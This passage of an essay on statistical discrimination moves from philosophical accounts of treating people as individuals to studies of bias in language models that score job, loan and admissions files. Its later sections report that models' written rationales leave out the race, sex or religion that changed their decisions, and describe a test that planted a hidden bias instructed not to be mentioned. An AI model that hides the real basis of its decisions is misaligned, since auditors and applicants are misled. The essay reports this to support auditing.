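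Suppose a Black applicant has a low score because an employer discriminated against them. On Hellman's view, a lender that refuses the loan because of that score compounds the injustice, and perhaps it should approve the loan if the score is just below the cut-off. But the lender can't tell which low scores result from injustice, and US law forbids it to use race as a clue. It could be more lenient with everyone near the cut-off, or look for other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments, though Hellman warns that discrimination may have affected that evidence too.

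Eidelson's view requires the lender to forecast how borrowers will fare, but not to know anyone's history. He imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If that left them worse off than before, it could deepen the racial pattern, and the stricter criteria would be better despite their larger disparity. The same facts would weaken Hellman's case, because refusing a ruinous loan does not add to the harm the applicant has already suffered. Settling this would take evidence on how applicants just below the current cut-off fare over several years if they get the loan, which a study of denials can't provide.

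On either view, a lender could therefore be right to refuse someone whose low score results from injustice, but it would need to defend the refusal by its consequences. It would be laundering unfairness if it argued that the gap must be fair because credit scores explain it.

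## Whether more information treats a person as an individual

A lender accused of compounding an old injustice might answer that a credit score is at least a fact about the applicant herself, not about her race or sex. That answer draws on a common moral argument for giving decision-makers more information:

1. People have a claim to be judged as individuals.
2. Judging someone by a group average violates that claim.
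3. Each further relevant fact makes the judgement less about the group and more about the person.
4. So decision-makers come closer to honouring the claim as they use more relevant facts.

US Supreme Court justices have often relied on the first premise, writing that the Constitution contains a "simple command" to treat citizens as individuals. The rest of the argument depends on what that command means, and Eidelson points out in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that the Court has said almost nothing about it.

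### Every prediction relies on other people

The second premise is doubtful because a credit score also puts people into groups. A lender turns down someone with a score of 580 because many earlier borrowers with similar scores defaulted. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), finds the same reasoning in the risk scores that courts use, which estimate a defendant's risk as roughly the share of past defendants with the same features who were arrested again. Adding features changes which past defendants count as similar, but the prediction still comes from what other people did. An interviewer who trusts a candidate's confident answers is also relying on experience of other candidates.

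Judging people by their group is not always wrong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a crowded grocery store, sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child knows nothing about the stranger except the group they appear to belong to, yet she does nothing wrong.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that all prediction generalises, and his definition of treating someone as an individual allows for it. In the version Beeghly quotes, we do so if and only if our treatment is informed by "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to us. An employer may then use a group average when nothing better is available, but not when the applicant's own record is at hand. How much a decision-maker has to find out depends on the cost relative to the size of the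 decision. A lender can reasonably spend $30 checking a fact before deciding on a $300,000 mortgage, but not before deciding on a $50 loan.

Under this definition, race is relevant information if it still helps predict repayment after the lender has considered everything else. A lender who ignores it then fails to treat applicants as individuals, a consequence the justices would not welcome.

Beeghly's main objection is that the definition is too lenient on ignorant people. In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told their staff not to serve a group of rowdy gay teenagers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. Beeghly imagines a man who grew up in a closed sect and has learned to despise gay people. From a bus, he sees a protest outside Dewey's and thinks the worst of every protester. He has no reasonable way to learn better, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's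 definition he may well be treating the protesters as individuals.

The definition also fits objects. Someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard is not treating the cup as an individual, but she does the cup no wrong. Beeghly concludes that the claim needs support from a deeper value, such as respect, and that even then it will explain only some cases of wrongful stereotyping.

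### Choices and circumstances

Eidelson supplies a deeper value. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) and his later work, he argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can reflect on their lives and partly shape them. A cup can't. Treating someone as an individual then involves two things:

- giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their life through their own choices, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available;
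- not predicting their choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose.

Eidelson compares ignoring people's choices to judging a work of art without considering anything the artist did to the raw materials. In his example, an employer rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. Beeghly illustrates the other condition with a guest who predicts that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. The guest belittles her if he thinks biology compels her to do it, but not if he only thinks she is likely to.

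The two accounts differ on facts that people did not choose. Suppose a parole board knows that a prisoner has completed a training course and that his father also went to prison. Both facts help predict reoffending, even among prisoners whose records are otherwise identical. The table also includes Jorgensen's view, which applies to criminal law.

| | The course he completed | His father's imprisonment |
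|---|---|---|
| Lippert-Rasmussen | The board must count it | The board must count it |
| Eidelson | The board must count it | The board may count it |
| Jorgensen | The board may count it, if prisoners know it matters and can take the course | The board must not count it |

On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a board that ignores the fact that the prisoner's father was imprisoned fails to treat the prisoner as an individual. Eidelson disagrees, because the prisoner did not choose his father. But Eidelson does not object to the board using this fact, as long as it also gives proper weight to what the prisoner has done. Respect for individuality, he writes, "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration".

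Jorgensen reads the claim to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. If other prisoners' sons reoffend, that doesn't weaken a prisoner's son's claim not to spend longer in prison. Courts and police may therefore use a predictor only if people can control it and know that it counts. Any unavoidable burden must bring a greater benefit to the people who bear it. These conditions rule out race, sex, a poor education, an unstable family and an address in a high-crime area, however well they predict crime.

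The prisoner has a complaint under Jorgensen's account that isn't available under Eidelson's. But a board that ignores accurate predictors will release some people who go on to hurt someone, and keep others in prison who would have hurt no one. Jorgensen accepts these errors in criminal law, where the state uses force against people. The case for accepting them is weaker when a shop decides whether to offer store credit.

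Choices are also hard to separate from circumstances. The prisoner could choose the course only if his prison offered it. Eidelson recognises that people choose from different options, and argues that a decision-maker may need to know someone's race to interpret their choices. For example, university staff are more likely to respond to white men who ask for their guidance. A graduate admissions committee that counts relationships with staff as a sign of initiative will overrate white men unless it corrects for this.

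Eidelson applies the same reasoning to Harvard's personal rating, where the trial judge held that any bias in recommendation letters was beyond the university's control. He replies that if the letters were biased, Harvard may have wronged the applicants by ignoring their ethnicity when it read them. On his view, judging people by their choices can require considering facts they didn't choose, such as their ethnicity.

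### Which group does she belong to?

The third premise assumes that adding facts moves a prediction toward the applicant's own true risk. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose default risk is above 20% and estimates a new applicant's risk from past borrowers who resemble her.

| What the lender knows about her | Past borrowers who match | Number who defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credit score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
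| Also that she is self-employed | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Also that she has run her business for ten years | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The lender would approve her, then refuse her, then approve her again, even though nothing about her has changed and each rate is correct for the group it describes.

A fourth fact could change the answer again. She runs a restaurant, as did 20 of the 400, and 5 of those 20 defaulted. That makes her estimated risk 25%, but a rate based on 20 people could easily be off by 15 points or more. If the lender keeps adding facts, the description will eventually fit only her, and there will be no past borrowers left to count.

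This is the *reference-class problem*. One person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't determine which one is hers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, suggested using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice for a lender, but a bank with more customers could use a narrower group and get a different answer, even though her true risk presumably doesn't depend on the size of the bank.

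More facts still help the lender. If it knew only credit scores, it would approve all 10,000 of these borrowers, and 10% would default. With all three facts, it would refuse only the 600 self-employed borrowers with newer businesses, 40% of whom defaulted, and the default rate among the rest would be about 8%. That is a good reason to collect the facts, but the improvement is in the lender's decisions as a whole, so an applicant can't infer that her latest figure is closer to the truth than the one before.

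The same problem affects a popular test of fairness. A risk score is *calibrated* within a group if, for example, 80% of the group's members with a score of 80% turn out to have the predicted outcome. Some philosophers, such as Brian Hedden, argue that a score calibrated for both Black and white people has the same evidential value whatever a person's race. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies with the example of Emily, an imaginary 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, which should mean 80%.

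| People with a score of 8 | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily belongs to all four groups, so calibration by race can't determine what her 8 means. Only a perfect score could be calibrated for every possible group, because the people a score gets wrong form a group for which it isn't calibrated. Computer scientists have developed *multicalibration*, which checks a score across a large collection of overlapping groups. Hu accepts that this can improve predictions, but denies that it shows what any one person's score means.

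Hu shows that calibration by race doesn't guarantee each person an accurate reading of their score. Testing for it can still be useful, and Hu leaves open other reasons for caring about it. For example, an auditor can learn that a credit score of 650 goes with more delinquency among Black borrowers than among white ones, which is important to know about the score. But race deserves this attention because of how society has treated racial groups, not because a person's racial group gives the most accurate estimate of their risk.

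### What people do with individual facts

The moral argument also assumes that decision-makers who learn about an individual will rely less on the group. Psychologists call facts about an individual *individuating information*. *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2025) first reviews an earlier meta-analysis of studies in which people stated their judgements openly. The average effect of highly relevant individuating information was *r* = 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the information completely determines the judgement. The effect of knowing a person's group was only 0.25, even when participants knew nothing else about the person. Squaring these figures shows that individual facts explain about 50% of the variation in judgements and groups about 6%.

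That supports the argument for adding information, but the size of the effect depends on the facts researchers choose. An experiment that contrasts a brilliant student with a failing one will produce a large effect, but real applicants for the same job are usually more alike. When their records are equal, even a weak influence of race can decide who is called back. In the ban-the-box experiment, for example, employers had detailed applications but still favoured those with white names.

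People may also hide their biases when researchers ask directly, so psychologists use indirect measures as well. The most common is the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "man" shares a key with "tall" than when "woman" does, researchers infer that they associate men with height. Some psychologists interpret the scores differently, but one meta-analysis found that direct and indirect measures predict behaviour toward members of other groups about equally well.

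Facts about an individual usually weaken stereotypes on these tests, but by varying amounts. In some experiments they reversed the stereotype, much as someone who learned that Joan is six feet tall and John is five foot six might associate Joan with height. In one experiment, an implicit bias about race and intelligence disappeared when participants learned that a Black person and a white person were equally intelligent. In others, the bias shrank but remained. Individual facts had little or no effect on how much participants generally liked or disliked a person because of their group.

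In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, participants considered a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Their stated beliefs followed the facts about who was the doctor, but their implicit beliefs still followed the stereotype. When both people were men, the implicit beliefs followed the facts too, so participants could absorb the information when it did not conflict with a stereotype about sex.

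Facts about a person seem to matter more when people have no history with that person's group. *Individuating Rather Than Group Information Dominates Evaluations of Members From Newly Learned Social Groups* found that such facts outweighed group information even in general evaluations. But Rubinstein and Jussim exclude studies of new groups from their review because they think people perceive these groups fundamentally differently from familiar ones, such as races.

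Facts that bear directly on the job are therefore likely to reduce an employer's stereotyping the most. A work sample shows how well an applicant does the work, which the employer would have to guess from a friendly paragraph about hobbies. Neither is likely to help much when an interviewer simply likes members of one group more.

### Reasons not to know

Even if more facts always led to better judgements, people could have good reasons to keep some private. Bank records can help an applicant with no credit history, but they also show visits to a clinic, donations to a church and payments to a divorce lawyer. An applicant who must hand over all this to be judged as an individual may reasonably prefer a less accurate judgement.

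Making disclosure voluntary may not protect people who want to keep their records private. Suppose a third of applicants have a 5% risk of default, a third 15% and a third 25%. If nobody discloses anything, the lender treats everyone as a 15% risk. The safest applicants then have a reason to disclose their records, and once they do, the average risk of the rest is 20%. Now those with a 15% risk gain by disclosing too, and the lender has reason to treat anyone who still refuses as a 25% risk. Someone who refuses only to protect their privacy gets that same estimate, whatever their actual risk.

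Using more facts also makes it harder for people to know what will count against them. Someone can plan around a rule with five published criteria, but not around a model that combines hundreds of purchases and searches. Organisations often keep their criteria secret to stop people from gaming them. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if people can easily meet a criterion without changing what it is supposed to measure. Students who study for a law-school admission test, for instance, also become better prepared for law school.

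Fairness sometimes requires ignoring known differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frederick Schauer's example of airport security, where everyone puts their bags through the scanner although some passengers are much less likely than others to carry a weapon. The inconvenience is small, and sharing it equally avoids singling out the many innocent people who belong to a higher-risk group.

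A fresh start is harder to justify, because it requires decision-makers to ignore something the person did. US credit bureaus generally have to drop missed payments from a person's report after seven years and most bankruptcies after ten, even though older records might still help predict default. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a lender that had an older record and ignored it would treat the borrower less as an individual. Eidelson's account doesn't support the time limit either, because the missed payments may reflect the borrower's choices, and respecting those choices never requires ignoring a relevant fact.

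The best reason for a time limit is that people have fewer ways to change course, and less reason to try, if one bad year counts against them for life. Eidelson treats this kind of effect on a person's future autonomy as a separate moral concern from respect for their past choices. The two concerns can conflict, since a borrower who has paid reliably for eight years wants the lender to look closely at those years but not at the year before them.

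How well a fresh start works depends on what the decision-maker can still see. A lender who can't see an eight-year-old missed payment still has seven years of more recent payment history, and little reason to guess about what came before. An employer who can't ask a 22-year-old about convictions may have only a short work history and a name, and may use the name to guess whether the applicant has a criminal record.

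## Language models that judge individuals

Employers, lenders and universities can now give a person's whole file to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and ask for a score or a decision. Used this way, the language model is a decision model, but nobody chooses its covariates. Anything in the file's text can affect its output, from an alumni society to a turn of phrase. It also generates reasons, which can sound convincing even when they don't account for the decision.

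Language models are easier to test than people. Researchers often have a model score the same application under different names, with no memory of the first reading. Harvard's admissions officers could not reread an application that way. Because only the name changes, no other fact in the file can explain a difference in scores. In the earlier notation, *d* is zero for everything else in the file, so the average difference in scores measures *b*.

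The effect of adding information depends on what the information is about. *Qualifications* are facts about the candidate that bear on the decision. *Context* is information about the employer or the job, which is the same for every candidate. *Identity cues* are details, such as names, that reveal a candidate's group.

### Guessing who someone is

Models can pick up identity cues that nobody meant to give. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three small models from 2024 (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They trained a simple classifier to read the user's apparent group from the numbers inside each model. When users asked about foods or hobbies stereotypically associated with a group, those numbers often shifted toward that group, sometimes even after users had stated their own group. In one conversation, a man asked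 about clothing design and Gemma responded as if he were a woman.

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to guess the sex, race and social background of people who had written neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always guessed, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed tended to pick "male" and "white". The prompt asked for guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that these models guess unprompted when scoring a job application.

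Giving a model a relevant fact about a user can reduce the effect of demographic associations on its answers without removing those associations from the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined how models adapt the reading level of their answers to the user. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences between groups, but the models' internal representations still linked demographic traits with expertise.

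### More facts about the person

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) provides the clearest test of whether more information reduces bias. It uses 900 short descriptions of students, written at nine levels of detail. The least detailed gave only a label, such as "a low-income student". Others added vague praise or criticism, and the most concrete gave grades and attendance. Six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, two versions of DeepSeek v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and a Gemini Flash model) answered multiple-choice questions about each student on a four-point scale. The researchers then changed only the label and compared the answers with those for "a student".

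Labels changed the answers by an average of 0.19 points, up or down, when the descriptions were vague, and by an average of 0.07 when they included grades and attendance.

| Label | Average change with the label alone | With average grades and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Social class | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Race and sex | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The largest gaps were between social classes. Given no other information about a student, the models rated the post-graduation prospects of low-income students 0.59 points below those of "a student", and those of affluent students 0.39 points above.

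The formula for statistical discrimination predicts this, since the weight on the group average falls as the information about the individual becomes more reliable. But when the description was vague and negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", almost every label raised the rating, including labels for Black, white and Asian students. The formula doesn't explain this, because a guess based on group averages should raise some groups' ratings and lower others'. The models seem to have become more lenient toward any student with a stated background.

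The four-point scale may also exaggerate the benefit of detail. If a student's grades clearly point to one answer, a small preference for or against the student's group won't change that answer, though it might change a score out of 100.

Adding qualifications also helps less if a model values them differently for different people. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little discrimination against minorities on average, but the same signs of productivity carried different weight for different groups. Suppose a certificate adds 6 points to a man's score and 2 to a woman's, while a strong reference does the reverse. If the two qualifications are equally common, and as common among women as among men, the average scores will be equal, yet a woman with only the certificate will score 4 points less than a man with only the certificate.

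*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models gave marginalised groups more credit for the same qualifications but penalised them more when evidence of productivity was missing.

### Facts about the employer

Context can have the opposite effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple tests in which models decided whether to interview a candidate. They changed the candidate's name or another sign of race or sex and told the models not to discriminate. The gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

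They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model (one anyone can download), rose from 2 points to 11.

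GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in mid-2025, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given details about Meta and required to answer yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to be selective. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, which might have explained the direction of the gaps.

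A description of Meta is the same for both candidates, so it can't show which is better or justify treating them differently. Any gap it brings out belongs in *b*. An employer who tests a model on bare résumés and then uses it with a long prompt about the company hasn't tested the setup it uses.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's judgments, and not always in the direction that Karvonen and Marks found. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. These models were rating how well a job suited the candidate, so a low score might partly reflect a prediction that the company would treat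 the candidate badly. That could help a job-seeker, but a recruitment agency that used the score to decide whom to tell about the job would be helping the company to exclude people.

### A college name and a repair inside the model

Removing names from applications doesn't remove every identity cue. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They chose two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white colleges of roughly similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. Open-weight models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

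A college name can convey many things besides race, and it may be a legitimate qualification. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible came from changing the models themselves. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The repair works on those numbers:

1. Run the model on many texts about Black people and many about white people, and average the numbers for each set.
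2. Subtract one average from the other. The result, after some rescaling, is a direction, **u**, along which the model's numbers differ by race.
3. Find the midpoint, *m*, between the two groups' positions along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move its numbers to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else alone.

In symbols, the model's numbers **v** become

**v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*)**u**,

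where **v** · **u** is the résumé's position along the race direction. If texts about Black people average 2 on this direction and texts about white people average 6, the model treats every résumé as a 4. The researchers did the same for sex. Pope and Sydnor's method is similar in that it enters the population average of race for everyone, but here nobody has to record any candidate's race.

The repair reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the researchers had found the race direction using unrelated texts that signalled race in other ways. That suggests the models were reacting to race and not only to the colleges' other qualities. On a general knowledge test, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

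The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't use it. The researchers tested it only on Black and white candidates, and on men and women. Like any method that blinds a model to race, it also can't correct for records that mean different things for different groups.

### Which route the gap takes

Changing one name at a time can't show how much of a gap between real groups of applicants comes from their qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to find out by generating 60,884 résumés for five occupations. They used US survey data to make education, experience, names and home states vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then estimated path-specific effects for three routes from sex or race to the score:

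- through qualifications, meaning education and years of experience;
- through proxies, meaning name and state;
- directly, meaning by any other route.

Combining five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes and four models per format gave 120 cases. The models were older and mostly small, such as GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4o was among those that read résumés as images.

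In 53 of the 120 cases, qualifications and proxies both contributed to the gap. Only qualifications contributed in six cases, and only proxies in another six. In six more, a direct effect and an indirect effect cancelled out, so an auditor who checked only the raw disparity would have found no disparity.

Eighty of the cases used résumés with no photo and no stated race or sex, yet 49 of them showed a direct effect. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the missing attribute from other details, such as names, and used it. But an inference from a name should count as part of the proxy route, because the model sees only the résumé, and race or sex can affect the score only through something written there. A "direct" effect in these cases must therefore come from details the analysis missed or from errors in the estimates. The analysis combines variables with many values into broader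 categories, and if it did this with names, it may have lost some of the information they carry about race or sex. The 49 cases are good evidence that deleting race and sex is not enough to remove their effect, but weaker evidence about whether that effect is direct or runs through proxies.

Photos are a more obvious way for unfairness to enter a model's judgments. The researchers added computer-generated portraits to the résumés and compared 20 pairs of cases with and without them. In eight pairs, the direct effect became noticeably larger. An employer can learn almost nothing from a portrait about whether someone can do the job, so adding one can reduce fairness with hardly any benefit.

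Yu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the details into qualifications and proxies is a matter of judgement. Years of experience look like a qualification, but they may also reflect time spent caring for children, and an address could matter for a job that requires living nearby.

### The same record with a lower salary

Some models put women at a disadvantage when estimating pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that varied the candidate's sex (two) and racial or ethnic group (six) but kept work history, education and skills identical. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with training in fairness. None of the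 five was a leading model by the time the paper appeared.

The male versions had higher average salaries for every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The fairness training in the senior expert's description didn't consistently narrow the gap.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than the name. Male versions used words such as "decisive", while female versions used words such as "empathetic". A man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager", jobs that employers may reasonably pay differently. The researchers therefore swapped the descriptions between the sexes for 300 of the résumés and tested four of the models again.

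| Role given to the model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of the male descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruiter | 1.2% to 1.5% higher in three models, no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini | 1.0% to 2.5% higher in all four |
| Senior expert | 2.0% higher in Llama, no clear effect in the other three | 1.5% to 2.9% higher in all four |

Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which are partly qualifications and partly stereotypes.

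The researchers also told the models to base the salary on the name alone, though the models still had the whole résumé. The gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. That fits the pattern of models relying more on groups when they have less information, but the researchers had also told them to use the name.

### Why the direction differs

These results seem to conflict with those of Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps in favour of women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also found that models favoured women and minorities.

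| Study | What the model had to produce | Some of the models | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview or reject | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women and Black candidates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Accept or reject for an interview, loan or university place | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast | Women and minorities |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek | Men |
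| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Rating of how well a job suits someone | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 8B | Men and white candidates, with some wordings |

Keita and colleagues point out that the outputs differ, but they didn't test whether this explains the conflict. It could, because a salary estimate is partly a forecast. Women earn less than men on average, so a model that predicts pay accurately may give women lower figures, much as the hospital software gave Black patients lower scores by predicting their costs. Choosing whom to interview is a judgment about what the employer should do, and developers train models not to discriminate against women and minorities in such judgments, which may make the models overcorrect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* links the advantage that models gave to female and Black candidates to this later stage of training, though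 the models also penalised disabled candidates.

The age of the model matters too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models on the same résumé task. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest well-known one, favoured men. Ten favoured women, and the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no gap between the sexes. But Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women in some of Karvonen and Marks's tests, so the same model can give different results in different settings.

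Researchers also signal group membership in different ways, such as with a name, a pronoun or an explicit label. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) is about the conflicting conclusions this produces. A name also suggests age and social class, while a label may reveal that a prompt is a test for bias.

An employer therefore can't infer from a published study which group its own system will favour. An advantage for women in interviews also wouldn't offset a disadvantage in pay, and both would be disparate treatment if sex caused them.

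### Newer models and changing answers

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, though more capable ones were available by December 2026. Each model rated 572 CVs on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. Adding a name or a label for sex, ethnicity or region of origin had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or rankings.

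But the models' scores for the same CV varied between runs. The researchers ran the unchanged CVs seven times and compared the top five candidates in each run with the five who did best on average. A typical run of GPT-6 Luna left out about 30% of the five who did best on average, and a typical run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Changes of that size can hide a small bias. They can also make it arbitrary whether an applicant near the cut-off gets an interview, even if they affect every group equally.

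The result is still informative about averages. GPT-6 Luna's scores for a single CV typically varied by about 4 points, but this noise mostly averages out over 572 CVs. A rough calculation suggests that an average gap of well over a point would have been visible. The researchers also tested JEV, a cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of text and gives nearly the same answer every time. JEV showed many significant effects, but the largest was 0.37 points.

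These tests don't rule out the kind of gap that Karvonen and Marks found. Rating seven criteria separately may leave less room for a general preference than a single yes-or-no decision, and the researchers didn't add a company description or tell the models to be selective.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests models, including versions of Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, as agents carrying out tasks in hiring, lending and medical triage. It found no gap in lending but treats this as evidence only against a large gap, because the test could easily have missed a medium-sized one.

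### Reasons that leave out the reason

An employer may not be able to catch a model's bias by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never cited either as a factor.

Arcuschin and colleagues built an automatic search for factors of this kind. One language model reads 30 files and suggests what might influence a decision. The system writes two versions of many files, one with the suggested factor and one without. It reports the factor if the decisions change significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the model being tested cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased and not to mention the bias. The search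 found 85% of these biases.

The researchers applied it to seven models, all released in 2025, in hiring, lending and university admissions. Every reported effect of sex favoured women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. The search also found factors that the researchers had not chosen in advance. For example, two Gemma 3 models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone or in better English.

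In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, describing the applicant's debts as too high for the income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed.

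Such a rationale becomes laundering when someone uses it to make an unjustified disparity look justified. The debt ratio was the same in both applications, so it can't explain or justify the difference between them. If the lender defends the 3.7-point gap by citing the model's comments about debt, it is laundering the gap, even if every figure in those comments is correct.

| What changed the decision | What the rationale cites | Is it laundering to defend the gap this way? |
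|---|---|---|
| Religion | Debts that are the same in both files | Yes |
| A diploma that the job doesn't need | The diploma | Yes, as in *Griggs* |
| Fluent Spanish, for a job that needs it | Years of experience | No, but the rationale is misleading |
| Race | Race | No, the discrimination is open |

Arcuschin and colleagues likewise warn that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate. Conversely, the rationale in the diploma example is accurate but doesn't justify the decision.

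Getting a model to mention a factor doesn't stop the factor from influencing it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, choose the better of two texts with invented labels describing the author or the date. The labels often changed the verdict, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them. When judging factual answers, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B often mentioned the date, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, often noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant to the loan. Only a test that changes the background can show whether it affected the decision.

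Reading rationales one at a time has the same weakness as reviewing mortgage files one at a time in Boston, where an examiner could find a plausible reason for almost every refusal. Using the rationales as controls would be worse. Suppose an auditor records whether the model called each applicant's debts "too high" and compares only applicants who received the same comment. The gap between religions would shrink or disappear, because the model made that comment more readily about applicants of some religions than about others with the same debts. The comment is a tainted variable, like a biased manager's performance rating. The auditor should instead compare applicants with the same debts.
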